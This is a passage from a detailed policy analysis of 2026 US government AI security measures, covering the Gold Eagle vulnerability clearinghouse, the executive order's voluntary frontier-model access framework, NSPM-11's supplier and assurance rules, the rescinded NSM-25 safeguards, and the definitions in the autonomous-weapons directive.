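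Gold Eagle was not a finished system when it launched in July. In mid-August, CISA and the Treasury released the software that screens reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Even then, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found that most of the limited public information about the clearinghouse still came from the June order. The administration did not name the participating companies at the launch, although Anthropic had said it would take part and a White House official said that Gold Eagle would use Anthropic's Mythos to search for flaws. One other participant, the water utilities' information-sharing body WaterISAC, announced its involvement in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) and told its member utilities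 that they could apply to join directly.

### One flaw's route from discovery to patch

Ideally, Gold Eagle's organisers would know who was scanning which software, so that no two researchers spent time using AI to look for flaws in the same open-source library. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and has long worked on the disclosure of software flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that this "only works on the people inside the tent", because researchers around the world will go on scanning whatever they like. She thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

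The researcher next reports the flaw. Anyone can report one through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform run by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, as Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* explains that VINCE was CISA's existing platform and that Gold Eagle works inside it, though some accounts of the launch described VINCE as new. Reporting there is optional, and many researchers will go straight to the people who maintain the software. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, did not expect anyone to go to VINCE first, but thought it would be useful when a flaw "needs national coordination".

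Gold Eagle's software then checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it, and ranks it against the others. Lorenc called the worry about false reports "probably a bit outdated" because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Removing duplicates may therefore be more valuable than filtering out false reports, since many people using similar models are likely to find the same flaws.

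A report that survives goes to people at the CERT Coordination Center, part of the same Carnegie Mellon institute. They handle "coordinated disclosure", in which the finder privately tells the software's maintainers about a flaw so they can prepare a fix before it becomes public and attackers learn of it. Moussouris of Luta Security warned that the center had too few analysts for a programme of this size and that reports could wait weeks or months.

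A team of government and industry engineers is supposed to help with the repair, according to the White House official who described the process in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. This could be the most useful step for volunteers who maintain an open-source library. They may not have time to write a patch themselves, and users of old, unsupported versions sometimes write patches that nobody else hears about.

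The experts whom Cybersecurity Dive interviewed saw the best case for government involvement in the last step, getting the patch installed. Officials know which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so they can tell a utility which of hundreds of patches to install first, or how to protect an old industrial control system that nobody can patch. Speed matters because AI can now produce working attack code within minutes of a flaw's discovery, and the security firm Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind attacks by an average of seven days. If the flaw in the example meets all of CISA's tests, federal civilian agencies have three days to install the patch. Everyone else decides for themselves, and Krell observed that coordination does not create the engineers or maintenance time the work requires.

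CISA has since changed how it takes vulnerability reports. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* stated that CISA would launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, on September 17, and that anyone who wanted CISA to act on a report would have to use it after November 17. Researchers may still contact the center through the older platform.

### Trust, legal protection and the choice of the Treasury

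Gold Eagle only works if companies disclose flaws they have not yet fixed. They have reason to hesitate, because a store of unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Moussouris asked why anyone would break into more than a thousand software projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Officials were evidently aware of the danger, since they told reporters in July that they were still building a way to distribute information about flaws without leaks.

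Companies also fear lawsuits and regulators. Shane Barney, a former chief information security officer at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research that firms had little detail about how the government would protect them if they voluntarily reported a flaw. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some liability when they share information about threats and defences. It was due to expire on September 30, and an official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without its renewal. The administration wanted a ten-year extension. Alger (2026) reported on September 8, in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, that the House had approved an extension to December 11, 2026.

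Even that law may not cover everything companies do through Gold Eagle. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advised participants unsure of the law's coverage to look for other safeguards, such as contract terms. It also noted that Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure programmes, and that a company under attack should still report the incident through the usual channels.

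The Treasury's leading role drew the sharpest criticism. One argument for it is that the Treasury already works with large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Moussouris said that researchers and software makers had built decades of trust with the Carnegie Mellon center and CISA, while the Treasury had neither the mission nor the relationships. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software firm Corridor, thought the clearinghouse was unnecessary. He noted that Congress had given CISA the task of warning about flaws, before Trump cut the agency's staff and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. Stamos wanted to restaff CISA and leave the rest to private companies.

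Private programmes were ahead. The Linux Foundation had started Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, Chainguard had started Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat had started Lightwell. These groups can find and repair flaws without the Treasury, but they cannot order federal agencies to install a patch or draw on secret intelligence about what foreign hackers want. A clearinghouse that concentrated on those government advantages would have a clearer purpose than one that tried to inspect all important software. Moussouris similarly advised the administration, "Don't boil the ocean", and urged it to record a baseline so that others could later judge whether the project had helped.

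### How a model becomes a covered frontier model

Section 3 addresses the same danger earlier, before a powerful model reaches people who might misuse it. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to set up the process, consulting the White House and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. They finished the framework by August 1 but did not publish it, so the order's text remains the main public statement of how the framework should work.

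The agencies must first create a classified "benchmarking process" to test what an AI model can do in a cyberattack or in defence against one. They then set the threshold a model must pass to count as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.

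The order selects models only by their cyber capability. It does not mention the amount of computing power used to train a model, whereas Biden's Executive Order 14110 had required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A capability test can include a small model that is very good at breaking into computers and exclude a huge one that is not. But when both the tests and the threshold are secret, a developer cannot know in advance how capable a model must be to qualify. The order's test also leaves out other dangers, so a model would not qualify on the ground that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

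Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give officials access, subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property and against insider misuse. The developer and the government can also jointly choose trusted partners to receive the model early, to help protect critical infrastructure.

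The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the benchmark as something "against which industry may assess their models". The order itself gives companies a smaller role, since the agencies make the assessment and share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company could give the NSA its model and learn little about how the agency reached its decision.

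Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technologies, objected that developers cannot refuse the designation. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He is right about the text, which makes the NSA's decision final and provides no appeal. His objection is strongest for models already on sale, which the agency can test without anyone's permission. To test an unreleased model, officials would normally need the developer to give them access. The order attaches no duty or penalty to the label, although other agencies, customers or investors might treat a designated model differently.

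### Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners

The text on the White House website provides for government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before its developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Many accounts got this limit, the best-known number in the order, slightly wrong. Breaking Defense, for example, wrote that government agencies and trusted partners would both get early access for 30 days "prior to publication". That combines two stages and counts the days back from publication instead of from the planned release to trusted partners.

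Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and software makers on October 1 and to put it on general sale on November 1. Under the order's wording, government access could begin on September 1. Under the common misreading, it would begin on October 2, a day after the banks and software makers got the model.

The phrase "up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a company could offer access for a week and still be within the framework. The word "other" implies that the government is one of the trusted partners, the first to receive the model.

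The order does not define a trusted partner or give criteria for choosing one. It sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. It also does not require a public release or specify whether officials lose access when the period ends. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) noted these gaps and said press reports of a 30-day review before public release were mistaken.

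Sacks, who had opposed the 90-day version, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases". That will be true for developers that would have spent those weeks on their own testing anyway. A company that is ready to ship would still have to withhold the model from its partners for as long as it had promised the government early access.

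It could also decline, because Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models.

### Prosecuting AI-assisted hacking

Section 4 requires the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers or to commit further crimes once inside. It lists three existing statutes, on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, along with "all other applicable Federal criminal laws". It explicitly covers the use of AI agents to gain unlawful access to data that someone then uses for a crime. The section creates no new offences or heavier sentences, because only Congress can do that. Its effect depends on how many prosecutors and investigators the Justice Department assigns to these cases.

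### First reactions

Many early commentators agreed that the government should see powerful models before the public does, but disagreed over whether a voluntary scheme could achieve this. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supported the order but told Roll Call that he "would go farther" (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). He and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, already had a bill to make reviews of advanced AI systems mandatory under a new evaluation programme at the Energy Department. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had also sponsored it.

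Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said voluntary reviews could not deal with the security problems raised by models such as Mythos, and called on Congress to require them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the order's provisions on testing and early access and also wanted Congress to make them mandatory.

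They argue that a voluntary scheme depends most on the companies least inclined to join it, and that one capable model released without warning could undo much of the benefit of everyone else's caution. FedScoop reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the voluntary approach the day after the signing. In its fact sheet, the administration argued that the government should work "hand-in-hand" with the companies that lead the world in AI and avoid the "top-down" regulation it associated with Biden.

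Just Security published a very different criticism, arguing that the order might give the White House a great deal of power because it was voluntary. On this argument, Trump gave up nothing by disclaiming a licence requirement, because he had invoked no statute that would support one and the courts would have blocked it. He could instead offer companies something they wanted. Leading developers that joined the framework would help write its rules and choose who received the best models first. They would also gain the prestige of government approval, and smaller rivals would struggle to catch up. Officials could reward friendly companies and shut out others with no public rule for a court to review.

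The article calls this way of governing the "Chokepoint State". It borrows the idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how powerful countries exploit their control of crucial points in financial and information networks. It compares the approach to the administration's compact for universities, which offered privileged access to federal money in return for new obligations. It also cites early advice from the law firm A&O Shearman, which noted that the order had no criteria for trusted partners. The firm urged companies to approach the relevant agencies to be well placed for selection.

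The order's text supports this argument's claim about discretion, because the tests are secret and the order states no standard for choosing partners. The prediction of a closed market is more speculative. Developers have spent billions of dollars on their models and need to sell them widely, so they would lose a lot of money by keeping one within a small circle indefinitely. Even according to the article, the order "may come to nothing".

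Hawley and the advocacy groups wanted legislation to fix what they saw as a weak scheme, but the article warned that a mandatory version could lock in the advantages of the largest companies. OpenAI's position gave that warning some support. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the order, and another executive told Politico that the company planned to press for mandatory evaluations of developers of advanced systems. A company with a large policy staff and good relations with Washington can meet such a requirement more easily than a start-up.

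In a commentary published by Mondaq (2026), a law firm argued that participation might prove "closer to de facto mandatory", since developers that stayed out could face national security scrutiny and reputational damage. Events outside the order soon strengthened that view, and by the autumn some analysts were describing the arrangement as a licensing system in practice.

The NSA's role was bound to attract notice because the agency handles both eavesdropping and cybersecurity. Its specialists can judge whether a model is a dangerous hacking tool better than most civilian agencies could, and such tests would lose much of their value if attackers could study them. But the NSA also has an interest in the result, because it could use both a model that finds hidden flaws and the flaws themselves to break into foreign networks. The order has no provision on whether the NSA may use what it learns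 from early access for espionage. It also does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government's separate procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for such use.

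## How the June 5 memorandum changes the buying and governing of AI

NSPM-11 governs AI mainly through what the government buys, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies depend on models that private companies own. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the government is a major buyer of technology it did not design and "cannot easily walk away from". Trump responded by buying faster and from more suppliers, while using contracts to limit each supplier's power over the systems it sells.

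### The four pillars

Under the adoption pillar, agencies must look for missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers", and work closely enough with industry to give their staff the newest models "without delay". Trump set no specific deadline, but Hegseth had already given the Pentagon a target of 30 days from a model's public release, so the pillar probably changes more at agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA.

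Under the adaptation pillar, agencies should normally use commercial and open-source technology from suppliers "large and small". They may customise a model or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, and should then share the result where possible. For example, an agency with a model for translating intercepted messages would offer it to other agencies.

The assurance pillar requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines each term. A reliable system performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some its designers did not intend. Steerability is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes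 of a system" and to take corrective action when necessary.

Steering mostly happens through training and instructions, while control means watching a system at work and stepping in. An AI agent that follows its instructions faithfully but acts too fast for anyone to check would be steerable but hardly controllable. Neither definition specifies who must be able to steer or control the system. Nguyen took steerable to mean steerable "to the commander's intent", which is sensible, but the developer of a commercial model does most of the steering before any commander sees it.

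The accountability pillar contains the limits on surveillance, censorship and bias, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for them "at every level of command". It creates no outside body to check compliance.

### Terms for suppliers

The assurance pillar contains the most specific demand on companies, which Nguyen summarised as no "kill switches". Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

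The wording covers what a company can do as well as what it does. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. The memorandum allows an agency to remove that ability by running its own copy of the model, or to accept a contractual promise from the supplier. A promise is weaker protection against the wartime refusal that the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic.

The sentence is also loosely drafted. The words about knowledge and approval come right after "materially modify", so a strict reader could conclude that the government may approve a modification but never a shutdown. The White House fact sheet applies the exception to shutdowns too, describing a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". This reading is more practical, because suppliers sometimes have to take a system down for repairs.

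Anthropic's Claude would probably have passed this test, since the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The dispute was over two limits on use in the contract. The memorandum does not mention such limits or include the phrase "any lawful use" from Hegseth's January strategy. Crowell & Moring nevertheless read the memorandum as an order to end contracts with companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". Officials may well apply it that way, given the history, but they would have to argue that a limit on use "prevents use" of the system, or that it is one of the "unnecessary barriers" in the adoption pillar.

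Section 3(b) requires the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to direct the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. This duty is ongoing and has no deadline, although Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) lists the terminations among the tasks due within 90 days. It also covers contracts in which such a company is only a subcontractor, so a software firm that built a planning tool on that company's model could lose its own contract unless it changed models.

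Agencies can end a contract for convenience or for default, and the memorandum mentions both. Termination for convenience requires no fault, and the government normally pays for finished work and some of the cost of winding down. A contractor terminated for default has failed to meet its obligations and may owe the extra cost of a replacement. A company that had kept to its Pentagon contract would have a strong defence against termination for default, even if its conduct contradicted the memorandum. Agencies therefore cannot fully enforce the pillars until they write them into their contracts. Crowell & Moring expected agencies to do so and advised suppliers to watch for the new terms.

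An agency head may grant a waiver to keep a company for up to one year if national security requires it. Trump's examples were operational needs, testing, sharing threat intelligence and other "mission-critical applications". Such a waiver would fit a case like the NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon called the company a supply chain risk. The agency head must personally report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not mention renewals. It also gives a company no right to notice or a hearing before an agency acts against it, though the company could still dispute the termination under ordinary contract law.

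### An update that makes a model refuse more requests

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a commercial model to study foreign biological weapons programmes. The supplier finds that members of the public are asking the model how to grow dangerous germs, so it releases an update that makes the model refuse more questions on the subject. After the update, the model will no longer summarise some of the agency analysts' own reports.

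If the agency runs its own copy of the model on a classified network, the supplier cannot change it without the government's knowledge, because agency staff must install each update. If the supplier hosts the model and replaces it overnight, it has modified a government system without approval. The agency had probably already fallen short of the memorandum, because it had neither removed the supplier's ability to make such changes nor obtained a promise not to use it.

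The agency and the supplier might then disagree about whether the change was "material", which is not among the eleven terms the memorandum defines. One extra refusal in ten thousand requests would hardly count, but refusing a third of an analyst's work obviously would. The agency could also argue that the update "degraded" the system, or made it unreliable because it no longer performs "as required". The supplier could reply that the model performs as designed. The memorandum applies in the same way whether the supplier made the change as a safety measure or as a protest against government policy.

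Getting approval could also be difficult, because Trump did not name the official who gives it or set a deadline for an answer. Suppliers update their models often, and some new refusals come from urgent security fixes, such as blocking a trick that makes a model ignore its instructions. If the agency took weeks to approve such a fix, its system would stay exposed, and its staff would wait longer for the newest model than the adoption pillar allows. A well-written contract would allow routine updates with notice but require testing and consent for changes in what the model refuses. It would also keep the old version available, so the agency would have the means of "corrective action" that controllability requires.

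One update would not justify ending the contract, since Section 3(b) requires a repeated pattern. If the supplier restored the old behaviour for its government customer, the agency would have little cause for complaint. If it refused, and did the same with its next two releases, the agency head would have a better case. Even then, the memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, and it is unclear whether a company's treatment of its other customers counts. The agency could end the contract for convenience, or for default if the contract had required approval for such changes. If no other model did the job as well, the agency head could grant a waiver and use the year to find a replacement.

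### What disappeared with NSM-25

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) was a much longer document than NSPM-11. In it Biden also wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, but he paired this with safeguards for human rights and an effort to build international rules. The detailed restrictions were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which applied wherever AI formed part of a national security system. It prohibited agencies from using AI to:

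- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised rights such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion, disability or similar characteristics;
- detect a person's emotions without a lawful and justified reason;
- infer religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
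- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence analysis that rests solely on AI output without warning its readers;
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Some of these limits, such as those on unlawful censorship and discrimination, survive because they only restated the law. The First and Fourth Amendments, the Privacy Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act still apply, and the law of war still requires commanders to take precautions to protect civilians. Congress separately declared in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. A president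 cannot rescind that declaration, but it is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. The rules on inferring emotions, inferring personal traits from biometric data and unlabelled AI analysis seem to have gone further than the law required, and NSPM-11 has no equivalent.

The framework also had a category of "high-impact" uses, such as tracking people in real time by biometrics alone or labelling someone a suspected terrorist. Before adopting one, an agency had to write down the system's purpose, benefits and risks, and show that it suited the task better than the alternatives. It had to examine the data, test the system in realistic conditions and, where feasible, have people outside the project evaluate it. It also had to train the operators, look for unequal error rates between groups of people and keep monitoring the results. The agency was not supposed to use the system if the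 benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.

Biden's officials gave agencies 180 days to start these checks, which put the deadline in April 2025, three months after Trump took office. It is unclear how fully agencies carried them out under a president who had already ordered a review of Biden's AI rules, so the rescission may have changed daily practice less than one would expect from comparing the texts.

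The memorandum also ended several reporting requirements. Previously, agencies had to give the national security adviser a list of their high-impact AI uses every year, and privacy officers had to report annually on their oversight of AI, publicly where possible. Seven departments and other bodies had to report their progress to the president every year for at least five years.

Both presidents allowed one-year waivers, but of different requirements. Under Biden, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a safety check and had to tell the national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and the intelligence community also had to publish the number of waivers each year. Under Trump, an agency head can waive the duty to drop a supplier and must report the waiver within 30 days, but the public gets no count.

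NSM-25 also covered dangers from other people's use of commercial models. Biden told the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to offer developers voluntary tests of whether a new model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. He told the Energy Department to test for nuclear risks. The June 2 order replaced only the cyberattack testing, and NSPM-11 did not replace the rest, though agencies may continue such work under other powers.

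Nguyen overstated the difference between this reliance on a civilian standards body and Trump's decision to bring testing "in-house". NSM-25 left each agency to test AI for its own national security work, and it had the NSA build a capability for classified tests of models' offensive cyber skills.

In its fact sheet, the White House made the similarly doubtful claim that NSM-25 had "fostered dangerous single-vendor dependencies". But NSM-25 called for simpler purchasing so that inexperienced companies could compete and the government would have "access to a wide range of AI systems". The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude Gov in March 2025, so its dependence on the company grew mostly under Trump.

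Trump ordered a replacement for the framework. Section 3(c) gave the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB until September 3 to issue a policy governing AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The policy should match the rules for ordinary civilian systems as far as appropriate, particularly memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued under Trump in April 2025. That memorandum kept a "high-impact" category with testing and risk assessments before use. A policy that followed it closely would restore much of what Trump had rescinded.

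### Surveillance, speech and bias

Until such a policy appears, the main limits are in the accountability pillar. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor speech, build in "ideological bias", or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. Small Wars Journal placed these limits among the clearest commitments to civil liberties in any American AI policy document.

The memorandum's commitment on surveillance adds little to existing law, because it covers only surveillance that is already unauthorised or unlawful. Anthropic had wanted a contractual limit because it thought the law had not kept up with AI. For example, if an agency could lawfully buy phone location records for millions of Americans, the memorandum would not stop it from using AI to work out their habits and friendships.

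Nguyen also noted that nobody has settled whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful. In practice an agency's own lawyers usually decide first, and people under secret surveillance seldom learn enough to sue. Nguyen wanted Congress to put the ban into law so that the executive branch would not decide alone what is lawful.

The memorandum and the publicity for it also describe the protected people differently. The memorandum bans unlawful surveillance regardless of nationality. The fact sheet narrows the ban to surveillance "against the American people", and ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributed the narrower wording to the memorandum. But elsewhere in the memorandum's accountability pillar, Trump referred to laws protecting the privacy of "American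 citizens".

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected to that phrase in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It pointed out that noncitizens who count as "U.S. persons", such as permanent residents, also have constitutional rights and privacy protections. The phrase cannot take those rights away, and the pillar separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution. Still, staff who rely on the memorandum could wrongly conclude that only citizens' data needs special care.

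NSPM-11 uses "bias" differently from the Biden-era framework, which was concerned with unlawful discrimination and with systems that work worse for some groups, such as a face recognition tool that misidentifies one ethnic group more often than others. The memorandum prohibits "ideological bias" but does not define it. The phrase echoes a July 2025 executive order in which Trump barred the government from using AI models with ideological biases or "social agendas". A face recognition tool with unequal error rates might still fail the memorandum's reliability requirement, but agencies no longer have a presidential instruction to look for such differences.

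Small Wars Journal called the enforcement "thin" because the memorandum provides no dedicated oversight or reporting for these limits. An agency head who keeps a disfavoured supplier must explain the decision to the White House within a month. The memorandum does not require a similar report when an agency uses AI for unlawful surveillance, although oversight laws may.

### Computing, testing and outside experts

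Much of the rest of the memorandum sets tasks meant to make rapid adoption possible. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until October 3 to revise their buying procedures so that they could bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The aim was to close "the capability gap" between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. The Pentagon had already begun this work in May through agreements with eight companies. Even with several suppliers under contract, staff who have built software and tests around one model need time to move to another, and a classified system may need new security approval.

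Trump also wanted more places to run these models, because agencies cannot put secret material on ordinary commercial servers. The White House science adviser and OMB were to draw up a roadmap by September 3 for giving every part of the national security enterprise enough computing power. Small Wars Journal lists the deadline as 120 days, but the memorandum allows 90. The roadmap should provide for high-security AI facilities and a test range, presumably for trying out AI in conditions closer to real operations. Both depend on funding from Congress. Norris noted in *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* that the June 12 memorandum on network security is coordinated with this roadmap.

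The Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI. Common methods would make a test range more useful, because one agency could rely on another's results instead of repeating the work. Language models make this difficult, because a small change in the wording of a request can change the answer, and results for one version may not hold for the next. The methods must also cover "sustainment," the upkeep of high-security systems after they enter service. A separate joint strategy, due the same day, was to set basic security practices for AI across the national security enterprise.

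In return for cooperation, companies may get help protecting their models. The NSA's AI Security Center leads this work with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence. They can share intelligence about threats, help vet a company's staff, strengthen data-centre security, and join exercises in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. The memorandum mentions distillation, which Kratsios had accused entities in China of practising on an industrial scale. Participation is open only to "willing" companies. According to Small Wars Journal, the NSA already had a similar arrangement with Anthropic engineers.

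The agencies also had to start exchanges for sharing AI data and models between separate secure networks, and to create a training curriculum on what current AI can and cannot do. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI, and the State Department must prepare a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. That strategy is much narrower than the diplomacy Biden ordered, which aimed at common international rules for AI.

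The most unusual task is creating the AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of experts from outside government who would help "as needed". By October 3, the Office of Personnel Management only had to "initiate efforts" to establish it. Crowell & Moring noted that the memorandum does not explain how the reserve would work. The firm asked on what terms the government would get access to companies' staff and confidential knowledge, and whether companies that want Pentagon contracts might come to be expected to join.

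Small Wars Journal added that security clearances take a long time, that an expert's employer may own the ideas the expert brings, and that the government pays less than AI companies do. A reserve could ease the pay problem if its members kept their regular jobs. But a member who advised the Pentagon on models while working for a company that sells them would have a conflict of interest.

Ordinary recruitment was moving faster. Graham (2026), in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*, reported that by the end of June the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management had launched War Force, a drive to recruit technology specialists. It operates under Tech Force, the programme that the June 2 order uses to find cybersecurity staff. The drive fits the memorandum's instruction to use new talent programmes, but recruits who become Pentagon staff are not the outside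 experts the reserve is for.

### Few visible results by December

All the memorandum's deadlines had passed by October 3. Apart from the weapons directive, the most important item due was the governance policy meant to replace Biden's framework. No public version seems to have appeared by early December. The committee responsible for the policy had other work, since Trump revised the committee's governance in another memorandum, NSPM-12, a week after ordering the policy. The annex due on September 3 is classified, and there seems to be no public confirmation that the White House issued it.

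Trump required the publication of very little else. White House officials were to review the joint risk strategy "prior to publication", so a public version should eventually follow. The science adviser and the National Cyber Director were to review the testing methods, which agencies would publish only "where appropriate". Agencies could complete the computing roadmap, the new buying procedures and the company partnerships without announcing anything, and it is unclear how many of these tasks they finished on time.

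### Continuity with Biden, or a change of direction

Early assessments of NSPM-11 differed sharply over how far it departs from Biden's policy. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, saw "more continuity than change" beneath the rhetoric. EPIC said the memorandum removed safeguards, and Small Wars Journal described a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

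Horowitz and EPIC were partly looking at different things. Horowitz wrote about principles, above all that humans in the chain of command must remain responsible for how the military uses AI. Biden's memorandum stated the same principle in very similar words. EPIC wrote about procedure, mainly objecting that NSPM-11 contains no list of prohibited uses, no high-impact category and no minimum checks. This is correct, but EPIC's statement does not discuss the governance policy that Trump ordered for September. While that policy remains unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether it restores the checks.

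Procedure matters because accountability often comes only after something has gone wrong. A superior can discipline a commander for relying on a faulty system, but a test before deployment might have kept the system out of use. Specific written checks are also more useful than general commitments when trust is low, and Horowitz thought the memorandum's central weakness was that many people would not trust this White House to follow through on its words about accountability and the rule of law.

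Americans for Responsible Innovation was much more positive. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco quoted its president, Brad Carson, who called the memorandum "an important step" and praised its attention to technical talent, secure computing and testing. Carson had found the June 2 order too weak because it was voluntary, whereas NSPM-11 gives agencies binding instructions. The memorandum also addressed the group's complaint earlier in the year that the Pentagon was neglecting the hiring of AI specialists. But the group published its praise on the day of the signing, before agencies had begun the tasks it was praising.

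Nguyen thought the memorandum avoided a choice between speed and safety by requiring both. Small Wars Journal questioned this, since in the past more of one had usually meant less of the other. The timetable supports that doubt, because agencies had to speed up adoption from June 5 but the standard testing methods were not due until four months later. Until then, agencies could test models by their own methods, but those that wanted to move quickly had no common standard to meet.

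Nguyen and Horowitz also emphasized different points about the supplier clauses. Nguyen thought contracts and the threat of ending them gave the government some leverage over companies it cannot replace. Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing "the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies". The threat of ending a contract is more credible now that the Pentagon has eight other suppliers on its classified networks. But the government would still lose something by carrying it out, and would lose the most when the company it drops has the best model for the job.

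## The rewriting of the rules on autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth until September 3, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. News and web searches on December 6 found no new version. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest available and presumably still applies. The Pentagon may have changed the directive without telling the public, although it released both earlier versions. The defence policy act for 2024 requires it to brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) pointed out in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

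### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. Some Pentagon leaders came to see its review process as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems, according to Lawfare, and officials reissued the directive in 2023 mainly to make it clearer. The new version ran to 24 pages, up from 15, and added a flowchart, a set of ethical principles and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks.

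*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), available in full from AGORA, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone activates it, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may handle tasks such as finding and tracking possible targets, suggesting them to the operator, timing the shot and steering itself to impact, but the operator must decide what to attack. A specific target group might be one formation of tanks or one flight of aircraft, but not a whole class of target. A missile fired at a formation that an officer has picked out on a screen is semi-autonomous. A drone sent to search a valley and destroy any tank of a certain model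 is autonomous, even though a person chose the valley and the model.

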